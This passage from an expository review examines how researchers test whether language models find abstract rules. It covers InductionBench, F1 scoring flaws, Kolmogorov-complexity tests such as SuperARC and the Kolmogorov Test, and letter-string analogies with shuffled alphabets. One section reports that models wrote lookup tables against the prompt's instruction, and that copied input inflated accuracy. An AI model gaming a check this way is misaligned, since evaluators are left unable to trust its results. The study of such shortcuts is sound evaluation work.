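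The models still did poorly. In a hard setting, with four symbols, k = 4, three rules and twice the necessary number of examples, OpenAI's o3-mini found 63% to 73% of the individual rules, depending on the type of transformation. But its complete answer reproduced all the examples for only 10% to 30% of the transformations. The other five models, including GPT-4o, never did this. With k = 2, o3-mini did it for 70% to 100% of the transformations. Each percentage is based on only ten transformations, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

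The hard setting also requires a model to read about 680 pairs of strings, which makes it partly a test of handling long prompts. Hua and colleagues checked for this by repeating the same pairs, which lowered success only moderately. Adding new pairs brought it close to zero. They interpret this as a weakness in induction, since more evidence should help. But part of the drop may come from how success is measured. An answer succeeds only if it reproduces every pair shown, so faulty rules that happened to fit the smaller sample can fail on the extra pairs.

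InductionBench also asks for the rule itself, so its designers do not have to infer from a correct continuation that the model found it.

### A score that ignores order

Chakraborty and colleagues score answers with a formula called *F1*, applied to individual characters. It counts the characters that the answer and the key have in common, whatever their order:

F1 = 2 × shared characters / (characters in the answer + characters in the key)

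None of the following answers is exactly right, but two receive full marks:

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Shared characters | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYDY | YDYD | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DYD | YDY | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| SNBT | TBNS | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DYD | YYY | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| DYD | DYDYDYDY | 3 | 0.55 | 0 |

TBNS is the period program's wrong answer to the mirrored item above. In the last row, the model follows the alternation correctly but doesn't stop after three symbols, and it scores lower than a model that starts with the wrong letter.

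Chakraborty and colleagues found three typical failures among the models' mistakes, one of which was applying the right rule from the wrong position. F1 largely hides this failure. A model that always starts an alternation with the wrong letter scores 1.00 when the answer has two or four symbols and 0.67 when it has three, which averages 0.89 if the three lengths are equally common. None of its answers is correct, yet that average is higher than any model's reported average over all five rules. Qwen-7B's F1 of 0.842 means that at most 84 of its 100 answers were exactly right, and the true number could be much lower.

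Exact match, which gives credit only if every symbol is correct and in order, would solve this. The paper's public repository includes exact-match results, but the scores and correlations in the paper use F1.

### Examples from the test file

The ten solved examples come from the task file, so a model could see some of the test questions with their answers unless the researchers excluded those ten from scoring, which they do not mention doing. The effect on the average would be small. If Qwen-7B scored 1.00 on all ten by copying, its average on the other 90 would be about 0.824 instead of 0.842. Researchers can easily avoid this problem by using a generator to produce a separate set of examples.

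### The designers' defence

Chakraborty and colleagues call their two synthetic tasks "intentionally compact diagnostic probes". They present the study as a first demonstration and say that their inspection of the mistakes does not establish that compact hidden states favour abstraction. This is a reasonable defence of the task as a quick way to compare models, since a test with faulty items may still rank them roughly correctly.

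The test is less suited to supporting the claim that correct completions require internalising the rule, because copying is often enough. Its faults may also affect the comparison between models. F1 penalises a wrong starting position much less than repetition of one symbol, so two models with equally few correct answers can receive very different scores. The correlation between scores and compact hidden states might therefore partly reflect how models fail, or how well they copy.

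### Comparing models with simple programs

Reporting the score of a simple baseline, such as the period program, would show how much of a result needs explaining. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) is built around comparisons with such baselines. CLadder, discussed later, raises the same issue with trained classifiers.

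The researchers generated artificial languages at random, each defined by a machine with three internal states that reads the symbols a, b and c. Each symbol moves the machine from one state to another, and a string belongs to the language if the machine finishes in an accepting state. The researchers argue that choosing languages at random avoids favouring familiar ones, but they do not claim that each language is absent from training data, because only 78,786 such languages exist.

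In one task, a model saw 30 strings of ten symbols from a language and had to complete a new string from its first five symbols. Any ending of one to five symbols was correct if the machine accepted the result, so valid endings were not marked wrong for differing from a single answer key.

The main baselines were *n-gram* programs, which rely on short runs of symbols. A 4-gram program takes the last three given symbols, finds them in the examples and uses the ending that most often follows. If it finds no match, it tries again with fewer symbols. A simpler program ignores the given symbols and chooses an ending that is common across the examples. Gupta and colleagues also wrote a brute-force program that tries every possible machine and keeps those that fit.

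| Method | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| Random ending | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best language model) | 82.8% |
| Common ending | 84.7% |
| 4-gram program | 89.6% |
| 6-gram program | 91.7% |
| Brute force | 100.0% |

The brute-force result confirms that the examples contain enough information. The common-ending program's lead over Claude is within the margin of error, but the 4-gram and 6-gram programs are significantly better than every language model. The comparison favours the programs in one way, because the form of the task is built into them, whereas the models had to work it out from the prompt. Even so, 90% accuracy on this task would not be evidence of abstraction, since a program can reach it by matching a few symbols.

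Gupta and colleagues also used a second task to examine how a model reached its answers. Each symbol was marked 1 or 0 to show whether the string up to that point belonged to the language, and the model had to supply the last mark. In one language, a string belonged if its symbols, read as 0, 1 and 2, added up to a multiple of three. None of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,000 written solutions mentioned sums or remainders. They described local regularities instead, such as that the symbol a leaves the mark unchanged. The model was right 93.5% of the time on the five-ninths of questions that such regularities are enough to answer, and 43.8% of the time on the rest. Many of its correct answers therefore came from these regularities rather than from the rule.

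Low scores also need careful interpretation. Across many languages, GPT-5 scored 83.6% on the second task when the prompt did not explain where the marks came from, below the 4-gram program's 91.1%. When the prompt said that a three-state machine produced them, GPT-5 scored 96.7%, about the same as brute force, which scores 96.4% because some of these questions have no certain answer. GPT-5 could therefore apply this kind of rule well, but often failed to recognise the kind of rule from the examples alone.

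## Tests that score how far a sequence can be compressed

In some tests, a model must write a program that produces a given sequence, and the score depends partly on the program's length. A model that has found the rule can write a short program; otherwise, it may have to list the symbols one by one. These tests measure description length directly, unlike Symbolic Pattern Completion.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part code

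The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. In symbols,

K<sub>U</sub>(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, U is a programming language that can express any computation, p is a program in that language, and |p| is the program's length in bits. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts Kolmogorov complexity, which limits how far anyone can compress one particular string, with entropy, which limits how far anyone can compress the strings from a probability distribution on average.

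The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No procedure can calculate this length for every string, because proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. However, the length of any program that outputs the string is an upper bound on its complexity. A test can therefore compare models by the lengths of the programs they find, even if nobody knows the shortest possible length.

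The twelve-letter string DYDYDYDYDYDY can be written in Python as `'DYDYDYDYDYDY'`, which has 14 characters including the quotation marks, or as `'DY'*6`, which has 6. At 8 bits per character, the first expression takes 112 bits and the second takes 48.

Many strings follow a rule only roughly, and a *two-part code* can describe these. The first part states a rule and the second part states whatever the rule leaves open, so the total length is

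L(rule) + L(string, given the rule)

If the eighth letter of the string above were K instead of Y, the first part could still be `'DY'*6`. The second part would have to specify one of 12 positions and one of 25 other letters, which takes about 8 bits. A more elaborate rule reduces the total length only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. When the program outputs the string exactly, the second part is empty and the total length is the length of the program.

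### The additive constant

The figure of 48 bits depends on Python as well as on the string. The same twelve letters have quite different lengths in other notations:

| Notation | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Twelve letters, each chosen from 26 | 56 |
| Python expression `'DY'*6` | 48 |
| Complete Python program `print('DY'*6)` | 104 |
| A language with commands for the five templates | 16 |

In the last row, choosing one of the five rules in Symbolic Pattern Completion takes 2.3 bits, choosing two different letters takes 9.3 bits, and choosing a length between 8 and 24 takes 4.1 bits. Describing the alternating string this way takes about 40 fewer bits than writing out its letters. The complete Python program is almost twice as long as the plain letters, so the string does not compress by that measure.

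A theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two languages U and V that can express every computation, there is a constant c such that

K<sub>U</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>V</sub>(x) + c for every string x

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which can run any V program. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. A 1,000-bit interpreter hardly matters for a string whose shortest program is a million bits long.

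The constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than the complexity of a short string. The visible sequences in Symbolic Pattern Completion have 8 to 24 symbols, and that many capital letters take only 38 to 113 bits to write out. The theorem then allows two programming languages to rank the same two strings in opposite orders. For example, a language could have a one-character command that prints a random-looking string, which would make that string simpler than DYDYDYDYDYDY. Few people would choose such a language, and alternation is simpler than random letters in most reasonable ones. But whether a mirrored string is simpler than a modular sequence of the same length depends on the language chosen.

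Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran into this problem in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, which uses a tiny language with five instructions that operate on a tape of zeros and ones. Because the blank tape is all zeros, programs produce zeros more easily than ones, and the first output symbol was a 1 only 28% of the time. They corrected for this by combining the language with a version of itself that swaps the two symbols. They could not correct for every such bias, and they acknowledge that the additive constant is about as large as the longest description they allow.

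The standard reply is that sensible languages give similar complexity estimates in practice. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) cites earlier work in which estimates for short strings generally converged across different machines, as long as the machines were "natural". This is a reason to trust large differences in complexity between short strings, but it gives less support to a ranking that depends on a few bits.

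### Letter series in human testing

Psychologists tested people with letter series long before anyone gave them to language models. In 1963, Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky developed a small language for describing the rules of such series and a program that searched for a rule and used it to continue the series. The main relations in the language are "same letter" and "next letter in the alphabet", and a description also gives the length of the repeating unit. For example, abmcdmefm has a three-letter unit made up of the next two letters of the alphabet followed by m, so the series continues with g.

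They wanted to understand how people solve these problems and why some series are harder than others. One source of difficulty is the number of places in the alphabet that a solver has to remember. A solver needs to remember only one for abmcdmefm, but two for apbqcr, because it interleaves two runs. This is a more specific account of difficulty than total description length, since two rules of equal length can require a solver to remember different numbers of places.

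In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado connected series-completion problems to Kolmogorov complexity with the *C-test*. They graded each series by a number k, roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) explains that the test used k from 7 to 14, because series below 7 looked trivial and the designers themselves found those above 14 very hard. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on some IQ tests, although the researchers describe their own experimental procedure as amateur.

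The C-test also includes a series only if one continuation is clearly the simplest, which addresses the ambiguity in some Symbolic Pattern Completion items. The series 2, 4, 8 would be a poor item because doubling gives 16 next, while adding 2, then 4, then 6 gives 14. A fourth term would eliminate one of these rules. The additive constant still applies because simplicity is measured in the designers' language, but requiring a clear gap between the simplest and second-simplest explanations makes a different language less likely to change the answer.

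### A small program that passed IQ tests

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) gives good reason to doubt that completing series shows a machine is intelligent, even if people who do well on series completion also do well on many other intellectual tasks. The program scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words, and it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

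The program handled only a few kinds of question. For number series, it checked a list of possible rules, such as adding a fixed number, multiplying by a fixed number, squares, cubes and Fibonacci sequences, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. It could also combine rules. For example, in 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each term from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the average score from random guessing on the kinds of question it could not handle.

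Although the C-test grades its series by complexity, k, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the same program solved some items with high values of k and scored slightly better than people overall. They conclude that the mathematical account of the items was sound, but that a good score does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Programmers can write a program that solves hard items and fails easy ones, and there is no natural population of machines in which to check what else a high score correlates with.

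The program found the right rule for many series it had never seen, so it met one part of the definition of abstraction used here. But its programmers had supplied the possible rules, and it only had to choose among them. Language models are a less clear case, because nobody writes the rules into them, but they may have learned a similar list from the many puzzles in their training data.

### The KoLMogorov Test

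*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has no fixed list of answers. It gives a model a sequence of numbers, usually between 0 and 255, and asks for the shortest program that reproduces it. Some sequences come from real audio, text and DNA. A generator makes the others by sampling programs in a small language made for the test and running them.

The language has four kinds of function:

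- *Initiators* create a sequence, such as a run of increasing numbers, one number repeated, or a fixed list.
- *Modifiers* change a sequence, for instance by reversing it, repeating it or adding a constant to each number.
- *Filters* keep some of the numbers, such as the even ones.
- *Mergers* combine two sequences by joining them end to end, alternating their elements or adding them together.

The generator starts with one to five initiators, applies randomly chosen modifiers and filters, and merges the results. An example by Yoran and colleagues has 74 numbers of 8 bits each, or 592 bits in total. A program in the language describes it in 320 bits:

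| Part of the sequence | How many numbers | Bits written out | Bits in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numbers, starting 152, 89, 99 | 22 | 176 | 181 |
| 110 to 173 in steps of 3 | 22 | 176 | 24 |
| 156 to 163 in steps of 1 | 8 | 64 | 21 |
| 182 to 252 in steps of 5 | 15 | 120 | 24 |
| Seven of the arbitrary numbers again | 7 | 56 | 23 |
| Instruction that joins the parts | – | – | 47 |
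| Total | 74 | 592 | 320 |

The program saves space only on the three runs and the repeated part, and the arbitrary numbers make up more than half of its length. The common compression tool gzip, which looks for repeated strings and frequent characters, cannot get this sequence below 592 bits, because a run such as 110, 113, 116 never repeats a number.

A language model can also compress the sequence without writing a program. *Arithmetic coding* stores each number in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the same example, this takes 416 bits. The model gives 173, the last number of the first run, a probability of about 0.25, so it takes 2 bits. The next number, 156, starts a new run and has a probability of 0.0005, so it needs 11. Each unexpected number adds bits separately, and the encoding contains no explicit rule. Recovering the sequence also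 requires the whole language model, which is not counted in the 416 bits.

#### Scoring

Yoran and colleagues report three measures. *Accuracy* is the percentage of programs that output exactly the right sequence. *Compression rate* is the length of the program divided by the length of the original sequence, so lower is better. If the program is wrong, the original sequence is stored instead, and one extra bit records which was stored. *Precision* is calculated only for correct programs. It is their length divided by the length of the gzip version of the sequence, so a value below 1 means better compression than gzip.

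The measured length of a program depends heavily on how it is stored. The researchers tested this with programs written by one of their own models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. When they stored the programs as plain text, the compression rate was 5.26, meaning the programs were about five times as long as the original sequences. When they compressed the programs with gzip, the rate fell to 0.59. This is the same difficulty that the additive constant causes for short sequences, and the sequences in this test average only 76 numbers.

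#### Results

| Model | Accuracy, generated sequences | Precision, generated sequences | Accuracy, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.3% | 2.18 | 6.5–35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.65 | 36.4–83.8% |
| SeqCoder-8B | 92.5% | 0.56 | 0.0–0.1% |

Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a million pairs of programs and sequences from their generator. The other two models wrote Python from a prompt with no examples. The precision figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers compressed the Python programs with gzip but encoded SeqCoder's programs with a code designed for the language it writes in.

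GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and o1-mini all date from 2024. An early reasoning model, o1-mini got 47.0% of a sample of generated sequences right. These models' scores are a poor guide to current models, which write much better code.

GPT-4o's high accuracy on real data is misleading. Yoran and colleagues inspected 25 correct programs per type of data for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. On real data, more than 95% simply repeated the input, sometimes by cutting it into several lists and joining them again. On generated sequences, only 20% did, and the rest used the patterns. Always repeating the input would give an accuracy of 100%, higher than that of any of the models. Yoran and colleagues say that nobody can game their metric, which is true of compression rate but not of accuracy.

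In most of the wrong programs the researchers examined, the model had misused an operation, for example by repeating a number too many times. In others, it had tried to copy the input and made a small mistake. Accuracy on sequences of up to 128 numbers therefore partly measures how carefully the model copies and counts.

SeqCoder's failure on real data is the most informative result. The generator kept test sequences out of the training data, so the model had learned to find new combinations of the rules, not just to recall old sequences. But this skill barely helped it compress sound, text or DNA.

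One possible reason is that the generator uses at most five fixed lists of at most 25 numbers each, so a program of the kind SeqCoder learned to write can spell out at most 125 arbitrary numbers. Most of the real sequences had 128. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller SeqCoder model got only 6.5% of audio sequences right when they had 64 numbers, which three lists could hold. Short pieces of real data may also have no short program in this language. Gzip made 128-byte pieces of DNA about 18% longer, and arithmetic coding with a language model shortened them by only 25%. The regularities in real data are mostly tendencies, such as some symbols being more likely after others, and the generator's rules cannot express tendencies.

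### SuperARC

The additive constant causes the most trouble for very short strings, and one research group has developed a method specifically for them. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues used this method in *SuperARC*, which they published in *Nature Communications* in 2026 and described as a test for artificial superintelligence.

#### Estimating the complexity of short strings

The *coding theorem method* runs a very large number of small programs and counts how often they output each string. Strings with short programs tend to come out often, since there are many ways to extend or vary a short program without changing its output. If a string makes up a share m of all outputs, its estimated complexity is −log<sub>2</sub> m, so one that makes up 1 in 1,024 outputs is estimated at 10 bits. The theorem behind the method equates this number with Kolmogorov complexity only up to an additive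 constant, so the estimate depends on which small programs the researchers run.

Running all small programs becomes too expensive as strings get longer. The *block decomposition method* therefore cuts a long string into blocks, looks up the estimate for each different block, and adds a small charge for repeats:

BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(x<sub>i</sub>) + log<sub>2</sub> m<sub>i</sub>)

CTM(x<sub>i</sub>) is the estimate for block x<sub>i</sub>, and m<sub>i</sub> is the number of times that block occurs. Split into blocks of three, the sequence 011011011011 is 011 repeated four times, so the result is the complexity of 011 plus 2 bits. Split into blocks of four, it is 0110, 1101 and 1011, so the method adds three separate complexities. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that block size can change the ranking of sequences, and that the method may miss patterns that cross block boundaries.

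#### The test and its results

The main experiment gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. The researchers sorted the correct answers into three types. A *print* answer writes out the sequence. An *ordinal* answer lists the positions of the 1s, which is only a slightly disguised copy. The third type covers all other correct formulas, and the researchers take these as signs of abstraction. The score is

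φ = δ<sub>1</sub>ρ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>ρ<sub>2</sub>/10 + δ<sub>3</sub>ρ<sub>3</sub>/100

where ρ<sub>1</sub>, ρ<sub>2</sub> and ρ<sub>3</sub> are the shares of other formulas, ordinal answers and print answers. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the formulas become simpler relative to their sequences, according to the block decomposition method. A model that prints every sequence correctly gets a δ<sub>3</sub> of about 0.76, and so a score of about 0.008.

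| Method or model | Other formulas | Ordinal | Print | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence, that newer versions often do worse than older ones, and that further progress requires combining the models with symbolic methods like the team's own. In a King's College London press release about an earlier version of the work, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus says the results are further evidence that language models depend on memorised data.

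The results are much weaker evidence than this suggests. The researchers' own method scores a perfect 1.000 "by design", so its score is a reference point rather than the outcome of a fair competition. The method looks up short programs that it has already found by running them all, and the same complexity estimates then determine the score.

The zeros for recent models are also questionable. Copying the sequence into a print statement counts as a correct answer, and GPT-4o mini did this for all 100 sequences. GPT-5.2 can very likely copy a short string of zeros and ones. The newer models may have attempted real formulas and got them wrong, or the prompt or grading may have lowered their scores. In either case, the drop from 0.008 to 0 is not evidence that they are worse at abstraction, because the older score came entirely from copying. It is also odd that GPT-4.5 ranks first among the language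 models, since it never gave an answer that counts as abstract, while Claude 3.5 did so for 6% of the sequences.

The binary sequences are classified as either patterned or random, and the scoring formula also conflicts with the theory on the random ones. The shortest program for a random string is usually one that prints it, so a solver that compresses perfectly should give that program as its answer. The formula awards this answer at most a hundredth of a point.

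Models scored considerably higher on integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of well-known sequences and restrict their main ranking to binary ones. This is plausible, but integer sequences may also have rules that are easier to recognise, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations. Excluding integer sequences also makes the models look worse in the main result.

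The researchers defend their measure of complexity by pointing out that the models fail on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate, and that the conclusions depend on broad patterns rather than small differences. This is a fair answer to worries about block size, but it does not explain why a model that can write working software fails to reproduce any of 100 short strings.

### An exact reference for short strings

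Ozelim and Zenil, who both worked on SuperARC, have since built a test with a better-defined standard. They ran every valid program of up to 13 instructions in the five-instruction language described above, about 86 million in all. Each additional instruction halves a program's weight. When a model sees some examples, the researchers discard every program that contradicts them, and the weights of the remaining programs give exact probabilities for the answer. If only two programs remained, with 5 and 7 instructions, the prediction of the shorter one would have a probability of 80% and that of the longer one 20%. (For some tasks, programs that run for longer also lose weight.)

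The test measures how often a model is right and how closely its probabilities match this reference. On the second measure, 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 is the score for choosing at random between 0, 1 and "end" at each step. The best models answered up to 92% of questions correctly, which makes SuperARC's scores of zero seem even more surprising. But 45 of the 46 models whose probabilities were available scored below 0.5 on the second measure. One version of GPT-5.6 answered 86% of questions correctly but scored only 0.33 on that measure.

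Of the models' incorrect answers, 41% were exact copies of an output shown in the examples, and after eight examples the figure was 70%. This copying is direct evidence of a shortcut, and unlike the match with the reference, it does not depend on which language the researchers chose.

The low match is harder to interpret. The models had no information about the five-instruction language, so they had no reason to prefer programs that are short in it. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and do not treat the gap as a failure of rationality. They also show that sequences of at most nine symbols can never rule out a different but equally consistent set of preferences, because the additive constant between the two may be arbitrarily large. They had selected test items by length, which made their reference a poor guide in places. Where it gave at least a 50% probability that the output had ended,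 the output had ended only 20% of the time. When they ignored endings and scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs still matched the reference less well than random choice did. The models' predictions about short binary strings differ from those of this machine, but that is compatible with finding the right rule most of the time.

Zenil and colleagues made a related comparison that needs no such reference. They measured how many bits 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, would need to encode digit sequences produced by small programs, and compared this with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred so far. After 24 symbols, the best language model had used 4.5 bits more than the simple code, and the median model 36.5 bits more. A predictor that gives the simple code a tenth of its total weight can never fall more than log<sub>2</sub>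 10, or 3.3 bits, behind it, so none of the models behaved like such a mixture. Some of the loss may have little to do with patterns, because the models also gave probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce. Even so, a language model isn't necessarily a good compressor of strings as short as those in Symbolic Pattern Completion.

### Lookup tables in place of programs

A program can reproduce a sequence without containing its rule, by storing the terms in a list. Scoring programs by length discourages this only when the sequence is long enough. In Python, a list of the first ten primes takes 27 characters without spaces, while a program that calculates them, `[n for n in range(2,30)if all(n%d for d in range(2,n))]`, takes 55. For the first hundred primes, the list grows to 372 characters and the program to 56.

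*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,000 sequences from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public collection to which mathematicians contribute. A model must write Python code that calculates any term of a sequence within a time limit. GPT-4o then checks the code for a lookup table, which stores terms instead of calculating them, and the model scores zero for that sequence if GPT-4o finds one. GPT-4o agreed with a human expert 86% of the time at first, and 95% after the researchers gave it six examples of the expert's decisions.

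Models used tables more often on sequences that the encyclopedia labels "hard", although the prompt told them not to. On recent hard sequences, the checker flagged 37.6% of the answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none from GPT-5 for using tables. If the checker were wrong 5% of the time, it would make about 12 mistakes in 250 sequences. That is too few to explain these differences, but it could explain gaps of a few percentage points between other models. GPT-5 produced an average of 63.8% of the terms correctly on easy sequences and 31.7% on hard ones.

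The benchmark's prompt gives the name of a sequence and the encyclopedia's comments on it, which usually state the rule, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can find a rule. The hard part is turning the definition into code that runs quickly, and some of the sequences are hard for anyone to compute. Because the prompt leaves out the terms, a model that writes a correct lookup table must have remembered them or worked them out before writing the code. In tests that do show the terms, designers can detect a lookup table without a second model by running the program beyond the last term shown.

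## Letter-string analogies: the same rule with different symbols

Researchers can test whether a language model has found a rule by asking the same question again in unfamiliar symbols, since they can't run its answer past the last term shown as they can with a program. A model that has found the rule should do about as well as before, while one that relies on similar strings in its training data should do worse. In this *matched design*, the two versions of a test use the same rules with different symbols, and researchers interpret a drop in score as dependence on familiar material.

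The longest dispute over this method concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s to study how people recognize that one situation is like another. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet.

The invented version prints all 26 letters in a shuffled order above the question. The first twelve are:

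x y l k w b f z t n j r

In this alphabet, w comes after k, so x y l k changes to x y l w. By the same rule, f z t n changes to f z t j, because j comes after n. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet instead would write f z t o.

The studies below use six transformations. The last column shows whether the answer contains a letter that the solver must look up in the alphabet, because the string to be changed does not include it.

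| Transformation | Ordinary alphabet | Invented alphabet | New letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | x y l k → x y l k w | Yes |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w | Yes |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | y l k w → x l k w | Yes |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | x y y l k → x y l k | No |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | x y l r w → x y l k w | Yes |
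| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | x k l y w → x y l k w | No |

The drop in score measures dependence on familiar material only if the new version is no harder in any other way. Researchers usually check this by giving both versions to people. Similar human scores on the two versions are good evidence that the new one is no harder for people, but it may still be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Most of the dispute is about that possibility.

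### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu started the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet, and GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem. It also did well on three other kinds of analogy. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

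In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) objected that letter-string problems might have been in GPT-3's training data. Webb and his co-authors had conceded this during peer review, since several websites discuss such problems. They had also written some unusual items, such as one asking what "cold cool warm" becomes if p q r becomes p q s, and GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorized the answers to those. But a good score on the standard items could come from familiarity with the type of problem.

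Hodel and West changed the original test by using the shuffled alphabet above and increasing the step from one letter to two, so that x y l k became x y l b. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the items right on the four transformations that need a new letter. On the other two, it did about as well as in the original study. The 121 students who took the same test at the University of Washington scored about as well on the changed items as on the original ones.

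This result shows that GPT-3's success did not extend to slightly different problems. It is weaker evidence about why, because whenever the main comparison with people changed the alphabet, it also changed the step, and it used only one shuffled order. Hodel and West tested the two changes separately on GPT-3 in what they call *comprehension checks*. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all of them except predecessor problems in the invented alphabet. They interpret this as evidence that it could process the new material, but a model could lose more than half its accuracy and still pass.

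The larger step may make the problems harder for people too. Webb had predicted that people would find the changed items harder, and the Washington students' results contradicted this. But about 200 adults whom Webb's team later recruited online did significantly worse with a step of two than with a step of one.

### Shuffling 0 to 20 letters

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more careful version of the experiment in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They kept the step at one letter in the simplest problems and shuffled 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet. For each level of shuffling, they made seven alphabets and 420 simple problems. They also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. They gave the problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

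In the simple problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. The drop appeared across many shuffled orders, so it can't be a peculiarity of the one that Hodel and West used. Gradually increasing the amount of shuffling also helps show whether a model is using the printed alphabet. If only b and u have swapped places, a model that ignores the printed alphabet can still correctly change i j k l to i j k m. Such accidental successes become rarer as more letters move.

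Lewis and Mitchell also made harder problems with up to three *generalisations*, which are extra differences between the example and the string to be changed. The string might be in reverse order, for instance, or have every letter doubled. The table gives average accuracy across all alphabets.

| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
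| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

(The last two rows leave out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's figure for one generalisation, so that figure is not quite comparable with the others in its row.)

With three generalisations, shuffling made little difference to people or models. Scores were already low and had little room to fall, so this result is not evidence of robust abstraction. The matched design works best on problems that the model can usually solve in their familiar form.

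Part of the study repeated the 2023 experiment. GPT-3 scored about the same as before, but Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest problems. Whether GPT-3 outperforms people on these problems therefore depends partly on who is tested.

#### What the comprehension checks found

A model might fail simply because it doesn't understand the printed alphabet. To rule this out, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came after or before a given one. The hardest questions were about pairs in which at least one letter had moved from its usual place. On these, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 95% and 75%. GPT-3 got 82% of the next letters right, but it became unavailable before the researchers ran the previous-letter questions.

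This is strong evidence that the printed alphabet itself was not the obstacle for GPT-4, which could find a letter's neighbours and still failed many analogies that depend on them. But the check is easier than the analogy. To answer "what comes after n?", a model can find n in the list and copy the next letter, as the induction heads described earlier do. In the analogy, it must first work out from k and w that the example moves one place along, then apply that to n. The model also had to do this without writing down any working, because the researchers cut off each response at the end of the answer string.

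### The counting objection

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the invented alphabets test exact counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the list. They added that language models were known to count badly. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters of the invented alphabet were, for distances from −2 to 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time, compared with about 20% for picking one of the five distances at random.

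They then gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, without telling it to use code or what to use it for. It typically wrote a program that looked up each letter's position. In the example above, the letters of x y l k are in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those of x y l w are in positions 1, 2, 3 and 5. The letters of f z t n are in positions 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the answer uses the letters in positions 7, 8, 9 and 11, which are f z t j.

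GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but solved 21.7% of the problems without it. Webb and colleagues also told the code-running version not to run code, and it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

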